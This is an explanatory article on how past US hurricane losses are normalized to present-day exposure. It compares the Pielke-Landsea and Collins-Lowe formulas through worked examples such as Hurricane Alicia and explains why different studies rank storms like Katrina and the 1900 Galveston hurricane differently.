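# Normalizing historical catastrophe losses to present-day exposure

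## Why old disaster losses cannot be compared as recorded

Loss normalization is a method for estimating what a past disaster would cost if it happened again under the conditions of a later year. Insurers use it to judge how large a loss they could face, and researchers use it to look for trends in disaster damage. The method is needed because the places in old damage reports have since gained people and buildings. The nominal loss is the damage recorded at the time, in the money of that year. The normalized loss is the estimate for the later year, and that year must always be stated because the estimate rises as the place grows.

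The hurricane that struck Tampa Bay, on Florida's west coast, on October 25, 1921 shows how far a recorded loss can be from its present-day equivalent. It came ashore at Tarpon Springs, northwest of Tampa, with winds of about 120 mph, making it a Category 3 storm on the five-step scale US forecasters use. The National Weather Service's *1921 Tampa/Tarpon Springs Hurricane* describes a storm surge (seawater that the wind pushes ashore) of up to 11 feet, ships smashing into the docks, and about eight deaths. Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, put the nominal loss at $3 million. By their estimate, the same storm would have cost $7.3 billion in 2022, more than 2,400 times as much. That ranks it 54th among US hurricanes since 1900.

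Inflation explains only a small part of the gap. The National Weather Service's *Anniversary of the 1921 Hurricane* starts from a higher nominal loss, $5 million, and gives its present-day value as over $72 million, roughly what a correction for prices alone would produce. The same factor of about 14 would raise the $3 million loss to some $43 million, and $7.3 billion is still about 170 times as large. Growth in population, buildings and wealth accounts for the rest. Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, had 88,000 residents at the time and has 1.5 million now, according to FOX 13 News' *When was the last time Tampa Bay took a direct hit*. *Innovative ways analyse historical loss events*, from the reinsurer Munich Re, distinguishes what an old event would cost in today's money from the damage it would cause if it happened today. The $72 million is the 1921 loss in today's money, while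 the $7.3 billion is an estimate of the damage the same hurricane would cause now.

The nominal figure is itself uncertain. The National Weather Service's *1921 Hurricane Inundates West Florida* gives an early estimate of around $5 million and a final one of less than $2 million, while Bay News 9's *Hurricane of 1921 inundated Tampa Bay with a 10 ft surge* (2020) gives more than $10 million. Normalization multiplies the nominal figure, so starting from the lowest or highest of these estimates would change the normalized loss from $7.3 billion to about $5 billion or about $24 billion.

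### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers split a loss into parts so that they can say which part has changed. The hazard is the damaging event itself, such as the wind, surge or shaking, apart from what it hits. Exposure is the people, property or activity that the event can harm. Vulnerability is the share of exposed value lost at a given strength of hazard: a mobile home and a concrete house on the same street face the same wind, but the mobile home will probably lose more of its value. For property, the relation is a simple product:

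loss = value exposed × share of that value lost at the hazard's strength

The hazard enters this twice. Its path decides which property counts as exposed, and its strength sets the share that property loses.

Suppose a storm hits a town of 1,000 houses, each worth $100,000, and destroys 5% of their combined value of $100 million. The loss is $5 million. Decades later, an identical storm follows the same path. The houses are still worth $100,000 each and built the same way, but there are now 20,000 of them, so the storm destroys 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. The loss is 20 times larger only because the town has more houses. Someone who saw only the two loss figures could easily conclude that storms had become far more violent.

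A twentyfold increase in homes is realistic for Florida, which had 445,397 in 1950 and 9,077,380 in 2019, according to counts by the researcher Stephen Strader cited in *Normalized Hurricane Losses in the United States, 1900 to 2021* (Pielke, 2022). *Normalized Hurricane Damages in the United States* (Pielke and Landsea, 1998) reports that by 1990, Dade and Broward counties in south Florida had more residents than all 109 coastal counties from Texas to Virginia had in 1930.

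Normalizing the $5 million loss from the invented town's first storm means multiplying it by 20. For real disasters, researchers must estimate the multiplier from inflation, national wealth and local counts of people or homes, but they follow the same reasoning, holding the hazard fixed and replacing the old exposure with the new.

### Short records and a few very large events

Actuaries, who set insurance prices, typically project property losses from three to six years of recent experience, according to Collins and Lowe in *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models*. This works for common losses such as house fires, but not for events that happen to a given city once in a lifetime or less often. Tampa has had no direct hurricane landfall since 1921, so a record of its recent hurricane losses would miss the event that an insurer there most needs to know about.

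Even a century is a short record for comparing hurricane risk between places. Collins and Lowe ranked each state's normalized insured losses for 1900 to 1999 and found that the worst storm in South Carolina, Hugo in 1989, cost about ten times as much as the worst in neighboring Georgia. No hurricane made landfall in Georgia in that period, although several major ones had hit it in the previous century. The difference probably reflects luck more than lower risk in Georgia. Chance matters even more for counties. In the same data, Dade County's average yearly loss is over three times that of neighboring Broward County because of two storms, while a typical computer model of hurricane risk put the difference at 27%.

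Waiting for more data does not solve the problem, because exposure changes between catastrophes and earlier recorded losses become badly out of date. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) gives the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused losses of $364 million, equal to $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates of the losses from a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion.

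Each old event is also worth normalizing because a few events cause most of the damage. Pielke and Landsea found that hurricanes of Category 3 and above were only 21% of the tropical storms and hurricanes that hit the United States between 1925 and 1995, yet caused 83% of the normalized damage. The Great Miami hurricane of 1926 accounts for about $72 billion of their $339 billion total. Without it, the average loss falls from $4.8 billion a year to about $3.8 billion. Including it at its recorded value of $105 million would lower the average by nearly as much.

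In 1992, the 1926 Miami hurricane, with its losses updated to present-day exposure, proved a better guide to possible damage than the catastrophe models of the time. Based on those models, many experts believed that the worst possible US hurricane would cost around $10 billion. A catastrophe model is software that applies simulated or historical events to a database of property and computes the losses. For hurricanes, it estimates the likelihood of each storm, the wind speed at each location, the damage to buildings there, and the share of the damage that insurers must pay. Robert Sheets, the director of the National Hurricane Center, told a congressional committee that a repeat of the 1926 storm could cost up to $35 billion, and added that many people thought this too high. Later that year, Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida, some way from the center of Miami, and did about $30 billion of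 damage there by Pielke and Landsea's tally.

Normalization is imprecise. Clark, who was arguing for simulation, wrote that even past losses adjusted for population shifts give "only very rough approximations" of the losses to expect. Normalization and simulation now serve as checks on each other. Companies keep their simulation models private, and *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* pointed out that nobody had yet tested the models' long-term loss predictions against a transparent baseline. Normalized losses could provide that baseline because anyone can recalculate them from public figures.

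### One estimate or a whole series

People normalize losses for two different purposes, and the method can be good enough for one and still fail at the other.

One purpose of normalization is to estimate what an old event would cost now. An insurer in Miami may want to know whether it could survive another hurricane like the one in 1926, and a rough answer will often do. Pielke, in *Making sense of trends in disaster*, estimates that the 1926 hurricane would have caused more than $260 billion in damage had it struck in 2022. Muller and colleagues estimate $178 billion for the same year, or $207 billion with a slightly different formula. The estimates differ widely, but all three are well above the $125 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005, and the insurer would draw much the same lesson from any of them.

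The other purpose is to remove the effect of social change from a long series of losses and see whether anything else has changed. This was Pielke and Landsea's main aim. US hurricane losses had climbed steeply through the twentieth century even after correction for inflation, and a 1995 Senate report took this as a sign that hurricanes were becoming more frequent and severe. But according to storm records, 1991 to 1994 was the least active four-year period in at least half a century. When Pielke and Landsea also adjusted for wealth and coastal population, the upward trend in damage disappeared. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the trend is really absent.

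A trend is much harder to get right than a single estimate, because it depends on errors staying the same over time. If every normalized loss is 30% too high, the slope of the series in percentage terms does not change, but an error that grows or shrinks over time looks just like a trend. An error that grows by 1% a year would be hard to notice within a decade, but over a century it compounds to a factor of 2.7. An error of that size would change the Tampa Bay estimate from $7.3 billion to either $2.7 billion or $20 billion, and the estimate would still be useful because the recorded loss is $3 million. In a study of whether storms have changed, the same error could easily be larger than the change being measured.

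Vulnerability is the most obvious source of drift. Suppose the invented town adopts a strict building code, and the same wind now destroys 2.5% of a house's value instead of 5%. The later storm costs $50 million, but the earlier one still normalizes to $100 million because the calculation adjusts only for the number of houses. The series shows damage falling by half, although the wind has not changed. If the second storm had been strong enough to offset the better construction, the series would have been flat and hidden a real change in the hazard. In *Economic ‘normalisation’ of disaster losses 1998–2020* (2020), a literature review, Pielke observes that development typically raises exposure while reducing vulnerability. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes the buildings of 2022 are no sturdier than those standing when each storm hit.

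Record-keeping can also change over time. For storms before 1980, Muller and colleagues mostly use damage figures from a weather journal, which compiled them from the Red Cross, insurers, government offices and the press. For later storms, they use figures from a federal data center that probably counts flood damage more completely. For this reason, they do not fit a trend line to their results, but they still present them as sound estimates of what each storm would cost today.

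### Where the method came from

As Clark's earthquake example shows, people were asking well before 1998 what old disasters would cost today, and Pielke and Landsea cite work from 1997 that made similar adjustments to past losses. Their contribution was a formula simple enough to check by hand, which they applied to seventy-one years of hurricanes from Texas to Maine. Roger Pielke Jr. was then at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and Christopher Landsea was at the federal government's Hurricane Research Division. Pielke later recalled that they developed the formula after seeing people confuse trends in economic losses with trends in hurricanes.

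Collins and Lowe followed in 2001 with a version for the insurance industry. They covered the century from 1900, used insured losses by county, and replaced Pielke and Landsea's population counts with counts of housing units. The census records people at their main residence, so a population count leaves out the vacation homes along much of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Collins and Lowe list a nominal loss of $2.725 million for the 1921 Tampa Bay storm and estimate that insurers would have paid about $1.6 billion if it had struck again in 2000.

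Researchers have since applied the idea to floods, tornadoes, wildfires and earthquakes, including outside the United States. For example, in *Normalised New Zealand natural Disaster insurance losses*, McAneney, Timms and colleagues adjusted half a century of New Zealand insurance payouts for the number, size and cost of new homes. Pielke's review in the journal *Environmental Hazards* covered 54 normalization studies from 1998 to 2020, and by 2022 he put the total at more than 60. The two original formulas are still used for US hurricanes, and Muller and colleagues applied both to storms going back to 1900.

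## The calculation, step by step

The Pielke-Landsea method multiplies a storm's nominal loss by three ratios, each comparing the later year with the year of the storm:

normalized loss = nominal loss × inflation × real wealth per person × population of the affected counties

The Collins-Lowe method has the same structure but counts homes instead of people:

normalized loss = nominal loss × inflation × real wealth per housing unit × housing units in the affected counties

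"Real" means adjusted for inflation. The inflation and wealth figures are national, and only the last ratio is local, so both methods assume that wealth in the affected counties grew at the national rate per person or per home. They also assume that losses rise in proportion to each factor, so that twice as many people means twice the damage. Some later researchers dispute this second assumption.

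### The data behind each factor

Muller and colleagues adjust for inflation using the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the US economy produces. Official figures for the deflator begin in 1929, so they use researchers' estimates for earlier storms.

Wealth is measured with a government series called "current-cost net stock of fixed assets and consumer durable goods." It gives the value of the country's buildings, roads, machinery, cars and appliances at each year's prices, less wear and tear. It leaves out shares and bank deposits, which a hurricane cannot damage. Dividing the growth of this total by inflation and by the growth of the US population gives the growth in real wealth per person. Using the growth in the number of US homes instead of population gives the growth in real wealth per housing unit.

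The wealth series begins in 1925, which is why Pielke and Landsea began their study with that year. To extend the series back to 1900, Muller and colleagues assumed that national wealth grew by 3% a year before 1925. They chose this rate, which matches growth from 1925 to 1928, over the higher 6% rate for 1925 to 2005.

Population and housing figures come from the census. Most of these counts are ten years apart, so researchers draw a straight line between them to estimate the years in between. They must also decide which counties a storm affected and which damage figure to start from, and both choices can change the normalized loss considerably.

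### Hurricane Alicia, worked both ways

Hurricane Alicia struck the Texas coast near Galveston in August 1983 and caused $3 billion in damage. Muller and colleagues use the storm to show how they calculate a normalized loss for 2022.

Prices in 2022 were 2.48 times those of 1983, so inflation alone raises the loss to $7.4 billion.

National wealth grew from $12.6 trillion in 1983 to $93.6 trillion in 2022, a factor of 7.40 in the paper's calculation. Dividing by inflation leaves a factor of 2.98. The US population grew from 233 million to 336 million over the same period, a factor of 1.44. Dividing 2.98 by 1.44 gives 2.07, so real wealth per American about doubled. Multiplying by 2.07 raises the loss to $15.4 billion.

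The last factor is population growth in the counties that Alicia's strongest winds crossed, Brazoria and Galveston. Their combined population grew from about 397,000 to 745,000, a ratio of 1.87. Multiplying by this ratio brings the normalized loss to $28.8 billion.

The Collins-Lowe method uses the same inflation factor but replaces both population counts with counts of homes. Between 1983 and 2022, the number of homes rose from 92.5 million to 145.3 million nationally, and from about 153,000 to about 313,000 in the two counties combined.

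| | Pielke-Landsea (people) | Collins-Lowe (homes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal loss, 1983 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Inflation | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| National growth in people or homes | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| Real wealth per person or per home | 2.07 | 1.89 |
| Growth in people or homes in the two counties | 1.87 | 2.05 |
| Normalized loss, 2022 | $28.8 billion | about $29 billion |

The wealth factor already includes the national growth figures, so they are not multiplied in again. In the two counties, the number of homes grew faster than the population. But nationally, wealth per home grew more slowly than wealth per person, and the two differences almost cancel.

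The choice of year affects the estimate far more than the choice of method. The Pielke-Landsea method gives Alicia a normalized loss of $7.5 billion for 2000. That figure nearly quadrupled over the next 22 years as prices, wealth per person and county population each grew by at least half.

### Why the price index drops out

The formulas contain an unnecessary step. Call the growth in national wealth at current prices W, inflation I, the growth in US population N, and the growth in county population C. Real wealth per person is then W ÷ I ÷ N, and the Pielke-Landsea formula becomes:

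normalized loss = nominal loss × I × (W ÷ I ÷ N) × C = nominal loss × W × (C ÷ N)

Inflation cancels because the formula both multiplies and divides by it. The normalized loss is therefore the original loss multiplied by the growth of the nation's wealth in current dollars and by the affected counties' population growth relative to the nation's. For Alicia, $3 billion × 7.40 × 1.87 ÷ 1.44 gives the same $28.8 billion. The Collins-Lowe formula simplifies in the same way but uses the number of homes instead of population.

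The choice of price index therefore doesn't change the normalized loss, as long as the same index is used in both places. If prices had tripled between 1983 and 2022 instead of rising by a factor of 2.48, real wealth per person would have grown by a factor of 1.71 instead of 2.07, and the normalized loss would still be $28.8 billion. The index does affect how much of the increase is attributed to inflation and how much to people becoming richer.

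The simplified formula also makes it easier to see how a shrinking place affects the result. The counties that Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005 had fewer people and homes in 2022, so their local factor is below one. Katrina's loss still rises from $125 billion to $234 billion when normalized by the Collins-Lowe method, because growth in national wealth far outweighed the local decline.

Errors in the wealth series affect the normalized loss, but errors in the price index do not. The rough price estimates for the years before 1929 therefore don't matter, while the assumed 3% growth in wealth before 1925 matters a lot for the earliest storms. In a 2006 draft of an updated study, Pielke, Landsea and four co-authors assumed 4% instead. Compared with 3%, a 4% rate raises the normalized loss for a storm in 1900 by 27%, and a 6% rate would roughly double it. For the 1921 Tampa Bay hurricane, the 4%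 rate adds only about 4%, because the assumed growth covers just four years.

Muller and colleagues call their 3% growth rate conservative, meaning that it probably makes the early losses too low. They point out that real GDP grew by about 3% a year from 1900 to 1924 and that wealth usually grows faster than GDP. Their assumption is even more conservative than this comparison suggests, because their 3% is in current dollars and so includes inflation. From 1979 to 2005, for example, national wealth grew by about 6% a year in current dollars but by only 2.7% after inflation. Collins and Lowe assumed 2.5% real growth before 1925 and 3.5% inflation before 1950, which together come to about 6.1% a year in current dollars for the earliest storms.

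Inflation does not cancel in Collins and Lowe's original calculation. Their wealth series was already in constant 1992 dollars, so they multiplied by a price index without also dividing by a price index. An error in the index would therefore have changed their results. Muller and colleagues' version uses the current-dollar series, so inflation cancels.

### When people and homes give different answers

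The two methods differ only in how they measure the growth of the affected counties relative to the nation. The number of people per home links the two measures. Dividing the Collins-Lowe formula by the Pielke-Landsea formula gives:

housing result ÷ population result = national change in people per home ÷ local change in people per home

where each change is the later figure divided by the earlier one. The housing count gives the larger loss if the number of people per home fell faster in the affected counties than in the country as a whole.

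Housing grew faster than population in Alicia's two counties, but it also did so nationally to nearly the same extent, so the two methods give similar results for that storm. Between 1983 and 2022, the number of people per home fell by 8.5% in those counties, from 2.61 to 2.38, and by 8.3% nationally.

The population and housing-unit methods agree less well for Hurricane Frederic, which struck Alabama and Mississippi in 1979 and caused $2.3 billion of damage. The 2006 draft by Pielke, Landsea and their co-authors normalizes this loss to 2005. Between those years, the number of people per home fell by 17% in the three affected counties, compared with only 6% nationally. The normalized loss is $10.3 billion using population and $11.5 billion, or 12% more, using housing units.

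The gap can be even wider in beach towns with many vacation homes, which a population count misses. Muller and colleagues find the largest such gaps on the coasts of west Florida and the Carolinas. Using housing units, they estimate normalized losses of $93 billion for Hurricane Donna, which hit southwest Florida in 1960, and $92 billion for Hurricane Hazel, which hit the Carolinas in 1954. Using population instead lowers each estimate by $22 billion to $26 billion, roughly a quarter.

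By contrast, the 1926 Miami hurricane has a higher estimate by population ($207 billion) than by housing units. The same is true of the 1915 Galveston hurricane ($158 billion by population and $138 billion by housing units) and the 1928 Lake Okeechobee hurricane ($147 billion and $129 billion). Muller and colleagues explain that this is because population has grown faster than housing along these coasts.

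Neither population nor housing units is always the better count. Housing units are closer to what a storm damages, but they leave out offices, hotels and factories. Collins and Lowe warn that their results will be distorted in counties where commercial property has grown at a very different rate from housing. Their county housing data went back only to 1940, so they estimated earlier numbers from population. For storms before 1940, the original Collins-Lowe method thus relied partly on population, and its agreement with the population-based method was weaker evidence than it looked. Muller and colleagues entered housing counts by hand from old census reports.

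Collins and Lowe also treated each county separately, which can affect the result as much as the choice of what to count. They used a hurricane model to divide a storm's loss among the counties, then normalized each county's share by its own growth. Because they were estimating insured losses, they added a factor for the spread of insurance. Hurricane Camille, which devastated the Mississippi coast in 1969, shows the effect of treating counties separately. Between 1969 and 2000, the number of homes grew by a factor of 3.2 in Hancock County and 1.9 in Harrison County. The other factors were the same for both, so Hancock's loss was multiplied by 27 and Harrison's by 16. Pooling the two counties, as Pielke and Landsea did and as Muller and colleagues do, applies one average growth rate to all the damage. The result is too low if most of the damage was in the faster-growing county, and too high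 if most was in the slower-growing one.

### GDP, capital stock and building costs

Calculating the wealth factor from a series that covers all of the nation's physical property, from houses to highways, assumes that the storm damaged a representative sample of that property.

Pielke and Landsea break down the $30 billion that Hurricane Andrew cost in south Florida in 1992. Insured private property accounts for $16.5 billion and a federal disaster package for $6.5 billion. The total also includes $2.1 billion of environmental damage and about half a billion dollars of lost farm sales. The formula multiplies the whole total by one factor, though there is little reason to expect environmental damage and lost farm sales to grow with the value of the nation's buildings.

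Many researchers outside the United States use GDP in place of wealth because nearly every country publishes it. GDP measures an economy's annual output, including services, rather than the property exposed to damage, so it works as a substitute only if the two grow at the same rate. Alstadt, Hanson and Nijhuis (2021), in *Developing a Global Method for Normalizing Economic Loss from Natural Disasters*, cite estimates that physical capital is worth about 1.4 times annual GDP in low-income countries, 2.2 times in middle-income countries and 3.1 times in high-income countries. If a country moved from the lowest ratio to the highest as it developed, its property per unit of GDP would increase by a factor of 2.2, and normalizing by GDP would put the losses from its early disasters at less than half their proper value.

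Alstadt and his colleagues at the catastrophe-modeling firm AIR Worldwide propose estimating each country's capital stock from its investment records. They add up the country's past spending on buildings and equipment, remove assets that have reached the end of their service lives, and value the rest at target-year prices. This gives a gross stock, which values an old building at what a new one would cost. The wealth series that Muller and colleagues use is a net stock, which deducts depreciation. Alstadt and his colleagues also leave out cars, appliances, roads and sewers, because they wanted to count only the kinds of property that people usually insure.

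Alstadt and colleagues tested their measure on US hurricanes from 1930 to 2017, normalized to 2018. The normalized losses from their measure were 23% higher than the Pielke-Landsea method's, 16% higher than the Collins-Lowe method's, and 26% higher than those from a version that used GDP per person. The GDP and Pielke-Landsea versions each totaled about $1.1 trillion, so GDP seems to be an adequate substitute in the United States, even if it has faults elsewhere.

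This gross stock gives larger losses than the net stock because it has grown faster per person since 1929. Putting a higher value on old buildings does not by itself raise the results. Only growth enters the formula, so a measure that was always twice as large would give the same losses. The gap is widest for the earliest storms because the difference in growth has had the most time to accumulate.

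Whether gross or net stock is more appropriate depends on how the recorded loss values damaged property. Net stock suits a loss that counts a 30-year-old roof at its depreciated value, while gross stock suits one that counts the price of a new roof. Collins and Lowe report that US insurers have gradually moved from paying the depreciated value to paying the price of a replacement, so a long series of insured losses may contain both.

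For countries without good local population data, Alstadt and colleagues drop the local factor and multiply the loss by the growth in national capital stock alone. This assumes that the damaged area grew as fast as the country. For Alicia, the same method with Muller and colleagues' wealth series would give $3 billion × 7.40, or $22.2 billion. This is $6.6 billion less than the result with the local factor, because the two Texas counties grew faster than the United States.

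In *Improving Normalized Hurricane Damages*, Martinez (2020) argued that hurricane losses should be adjusted with an index of building costs rather than a general price index. After making this change, Martinez found a higher probability of extremely damaging hurricane seasons than earlier normalized losses had suggested. If building costs have risen faster than other prices, the new index raises the normalized losses from old storms but barely changes those from recent ones. More past seasons then look as bad as 2017, when three major hurricanes hit the United States and its territories.

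The problem with this argument is that if the building-cost index replaced the GDP deflator in both the inflation and wealth factors, it would cancel out just as the deflator does, leaving every normalized loss unchanged. With a current-dollar wealth series, the index can change the result only if it replaces the deflator in the inflation factor alone. Suppose building costs had tripled between 1983 and 2022 while general prices rose 2.48 times. Alicia's normalized loss would then be $3 billion × 3.00 × 2.07 × 1.87, or $34.8 billion, 21% higher than with the deflator. But this calculation would count the extra rise in building costs twice, because the wealth series already values buildings at each year's prices.

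A building-cost index makes more sense with a wealth series in constant prices, like the one Collins and Lowe used. Such a series measures growth in the quantity of property, so applying the index counts price increases only once. The index is useful because hurricanes do much of their damage to buildings, while national wealth also includes machinery and cars, whose prices may rise more slowly than construction costs. Alstadt and colleagues instead track homes, other buildings and equipment separately, each at its own prices, so they need no separate inflation factor.

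The choice of index matters even more for comparisons over time. Climate Econometrics' *Spiralling costs* (2020), a summary of Martinez's work, reports that recent hurricanes did considerably less damage than the costliest storms of the early twentieth century once he accounted for building costs. It attributes the decline to better construction, sea walls and forecasts, and to recent storms missing large, vulnerable cities. These causes are plausible, but the choice of index could also produce some of the decline. An index that rises half a percentage point a year faster than the deflator adds about 65% to a loss from a century ago and almost nothing to a recent one. Before attributing the decline to these causes, it would be worth checking that the faster index was right and was applied only once.

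Construction prices also jump after a disaster, when thousands of owners need builders at the same time. Insurers call this demand surge, and by one estimate it was 5% in Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017. The recorded loss already includes it, so Alstadt and colleagues warn that normalized losses may be too high for places that went through a surge. Muller and colleagues suspect they are too low for old storms, because a repeat today would hit far more people and could cause a larger surge than the original. They could both be right, depending on whether the goal is to estimate repair costs at ordinary prices or at the prices people would actually have to pay.

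## How the recorded loss and the area counted change the answer

Two recent studies applied the same two formulas to more than a century of US hurricanes but ranked different storms as the most damaging. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the Continental United States* (Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues, 2018) ranks the Great Miami hurricane of 1926 first and Katrina third, while the newer study, by Muller and colleagues, ranks Katrina first. The 1900 hurricane that devastated Galveston, Texas, ranks second in the 2018 study and 19th in the newer one.

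Both teams used the same government wealth series and census counts. They differed mainly in the losses they started from and the counties they counted. The table shows their results from the Collins-Lowe method, which uses housing units. The 2018 estimates come from the published version of the earlier study, and the 2022 estimates come from Muller and colleagues.

| Hurricane | Estimate for 2018, $ billion (rank) | Estimate for 2022, $ billion (rank) |
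|---|---|---|
| Great Miami, 1926 | 208 (1) | 178 (2) |
| Galveston, 1900 | 130 (2) | 53 (19) |
| Katrina, 2005 | 119 (3) | 234 (1) |
| Andrew, 1992 | 104 (4) | 125 (6) |
| Galveston, 1915 | 102 (5) | 138 (4) |
| Cuba-Florida, 1944 | 71 (7) | 52 (21) |
| Harvey, 2017 | 62 (8) | 161 (3) |
| Lake Okeechobee, 1928 | 51 (11) | 129 (5) |

Rising prices and wealth explain some of the change between the columns. Muller and colleagues normalize Harvey's $125 billion loss in 2017 to $161 billion, so five years of growth added 29%. Weinkle and colleagues submitted a draft in March 2018 that used 2017 conditions, and its figures are about 3% below the published ones, which leaves growth of roughly 25% between 2018 and 2022. Andrew's estimate rose by 20%, about as much as growth alone would produce, and the estimate for the 1915 Galveston hurricane rose by 35%. But growth cannot explain why Katrina's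 estimate doubled or why the estimates for three of the storms fell.

### What the starting loss includes

Katrina's estimate doubled mainly because the starting loss was higher. The 2018 study started from $82.2 billion, while Muller and colleagues started from $125 billion. Using the higher figure would have raised the 2018 estimate from $119 billion to $181 billion. Adding 25% for growth brings it to about $225 billion, close to Muller and colleagues' $234 billion. The population-based estimates rose similarly, from $117 billion to $226 billion.

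Both starting figures come from federal agencies, which have added up hurricane losses in two ways. The older tallies cover direct damage, which officials estimated in the weeks and months after a storm. Weinkle and colleagues exclude federal disaster aid, lost business and effects on crop prices from their definition. They say the government's hurricane figures typically left out river flooding, which the National Weather Service counted in a separate table.

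The older tallies were less consistent than this. Six hurricanes in the 2018 dataset, including Agnes in 1972, have at least some inland flood damage in their totals. Pielke and Landsea's total for Andrew also included federal disaster aid.

In January 2018, the government replaced its list of the costliest hurricanes with figures from the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI), a federal data center. The National Hurricane Center's *Costliest U.S. tropical cyclones tables updated* (2018) explains that NCEI tries to count every cost, insured or not, that people would not have faced without the storm. Its figures include farm losses, payouts to individuals and federal disaster money for the states. NOAA, which runs both centers, includes federal flood insurance claims among its sources. It also uses data on how many owners have insurance to help estimate the losses of those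 who don't.

Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, estimate that freshwater flooding caused 28% of normalized hurricane damage between 1900 and 2017, about the same share as wind, and that storm surge caused another 35%. They describe these shares as subjective, but a tally that misses most river flooding could still be far too low for a wet storm.

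For Katrina, the choice of recorded loss matters more than the normalization. The National Hurricane Center adjusts the new official loss for inflation alone and gets $160 billion in 2017 dollars. In their draft, Weinkle and colleagues adjust the older loss to the same year for inflation, wealth and population, but get only $114 billion.

Weinkle and colleagues used the older kind of figure to compare storms across the century, since nobody can count the uninsured flood losses of 1926 in the same detail. That is a good reason when the goal is a consistent series, but the fuller count is better for estimating what a repeat of Katrina would cost. Muller and colleagues switch to NCEI's figures from 1980 onward, which raises recent storms in their ranking. If they had started from $82.2 billion, Katrina would normalize to about $154 billion and rank below the Great Miami hurricane.

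The same problem affects Harvey and Irma, which both struck in 2017. For that year, the 2018 study by Weinkle and colleagues used insurance-industry estimates of $60 billion for Harvey and $30 billion for Irma. The official figures are $125 billion and $50 billion. Willoughby and colleagues give the official ranges as $90–160 billion for Harvey, $37.5–62.5 billion for Irma, and $97.4–145.5 billion for Katrina. The 2018 study's starting losses for all three storms are below these ranges.

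The newer official figure is sometimes lower. The National Hurricane Center lists the loss from Hurricane Frederic (1979) at $1.7 billion, while Weinkle and colleagues start from $2.3 billion.

### Which counties count

The formula uses the affected counties only to calculate growth, so adding a county changes the factor that multiplies the whole recorded loss. If the list includes a fast-growing county that the storm barely damaged, the calculation applies that county's growth to damage that happened elsewhere.

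Muller and colleagues include the coastal counties within a circle centered on the point where the hurricane's center crossed the coast. The circle's radius is the radius of maximum winds, which is the distance from the hurricane's center to its ring of strongest winds. This was 10 nautical miles (about 12 miles) for Andrew and 30 nautical miles for the 1928 Lake Okeechobee hurricane. Researchers only recently added these radii to the official storm database, so earlier studies could not use this rule.

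The two Galveston hurricanes show how much can depend on the size of the circle. They had similar tracks and winds (about 138 mph in 1900 and 132 mph in 1915), but the circle's radius was 15 nautical miles for the 1900 storm and 25 for the 1915 storm. As a result, only Brazoria and Galveston counties count for the first storm, while Harris County, which contains Houston, also counts for the second. Willoughby and colleagues report that Harris County's population has grown 64-fold since 1900.

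An older dataset from the insurer ICAT, built on earlier work by Pielke's group, did use Harris County's growth for the 1900 storm. Leaving out that county's growth makes the estimate much lower. The 2018 study gives $139 billion by the population method, and four years of growth would have raised that to about $173 billion. Muller and colleagues get $58 billion.

There is a good argument for leaving Houston out, because according to a 1900 report quoted by Muller and colleagues, the recorded damage was from Galveston Island only, and other damage inland was "noted, but not quantified." By the same argument, even two counties are too many. Willoughby and colleagues note that the city of Galveston's population grew by only 26% between 1900 and 2010, while that of the mainland part of its county grew by a factor of 6.6. Using the city's growth alone would reduce the $58 billion to a small fraction,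 but it would ignore the damage that a repeat of the storm would do on the mainland, where far more people now live. Because the recorded loss leaves out the mainland damage, no choice of counties can give the right answer.

The Great Miami hurricane caused a nominal loss of $105 million, of which $29 million came from a second landfall in Mississippi. Normalized estimates for the storm kept rising until the rule for which counties to count changed. Weinkle and colleagues report losses of $75 billion normalized to 1995 (slightly above Pielke and Landsea's original figure), $157 billion to 2005 and $229 billion to 2017. The published version of the 2018 study raised the estimate to $236 billion for 2018. For 2022, Muller and colleagues get $207 billion using population and $178 billion using housing units.

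The estimate for the 1926 storm fell even though Miami grew. The storm's circle covers only Miami-Dade County, which has grown more slowly since 1926 than Broward County to the north, and Muller and colleagues think this may explain the lower figure. Growth of 25% alone would have raised the 2018 estimates to about $295 billion by population and $260 billion by housing units, and the newer results are about 30% below those figures. Pielke's higher estimate for 2022, more than $260 billion, comes from updating the 2018 dataset.

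The area counted for the 1928 Lake Okeechobee hurricane includes Broward, Palm Beach and Martin counties. The storm's normalized loss estimate rose from $51 billion to $129 billion, about twice what growth would explain.

### When the damage is somewhere else

Most of Harvey's losses occurred outside the counties where it made landfall, because rain caused much of the damage. For storms like this, the 2018 study used the whole state's growth. Muller and colleagues agree with the reasoning but still use their circle, to avoid choosing an area storm by storm. They acknowledge that the result may not reflect growth in the places that flooded.

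The choice of area makes little difference to Harvey's normalized loss so far. The landfall counties have lost people and homes since 2017, so using growth for all of Texas would give a somewhat higher loss, but the adjustment covers only five years. The increase from $62 billion to $161 billion comes mostly from the doubled starting loss. The choice of area will matter more as the adjustment covers more years. If Harvey had struck in 1917, that choice could have changed the answer as much as it did for Galveston.

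Muller and colleagues make an exception to using the circle when they have separate loss figures for different states. Sandy came ashore in New Jersey in 2012, but about half of the losses were in New York. They multiply the New York losses by the growth of all of New York State and add the two states' results.

The circle can also be too small, because damaging winds often extend beyond the area of the strongest winds. The National Hurricane Center's definition of a direct hit covers two radii to the right of the storm's center and one to the left. Muller and colleagues tried a wider area like this in their supplementary material, but kept the single radius in the paper because no long, reliable record exists of how far each storm's winds reached.

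Another weakness is that a county counts in full even if the circle covers only a small part of it. *Implementing Vulnerability into Historic Hurricane Economic Loss Normalizations from 1900-2023* (Mooney, 2025) addresses this by weighting each county by the percentage of it that the circle covers. A slightly larger radius then can't add all of a place like Harris County at once.

### Storms with no recorded loss

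Some hurricanes, mostly before 1950, have no damage figure to multiply. Earlier normalizations left these storms out, which in effect counted their damage as zero. Weinkle and colleagues assigned each of 37 such storms the median normalized loss of hurricanes of the same category that had struck similarly populated areas. Of the 37, 29 were Category 1, the weakest class of hurricane, and only one was as strong as Category 3.

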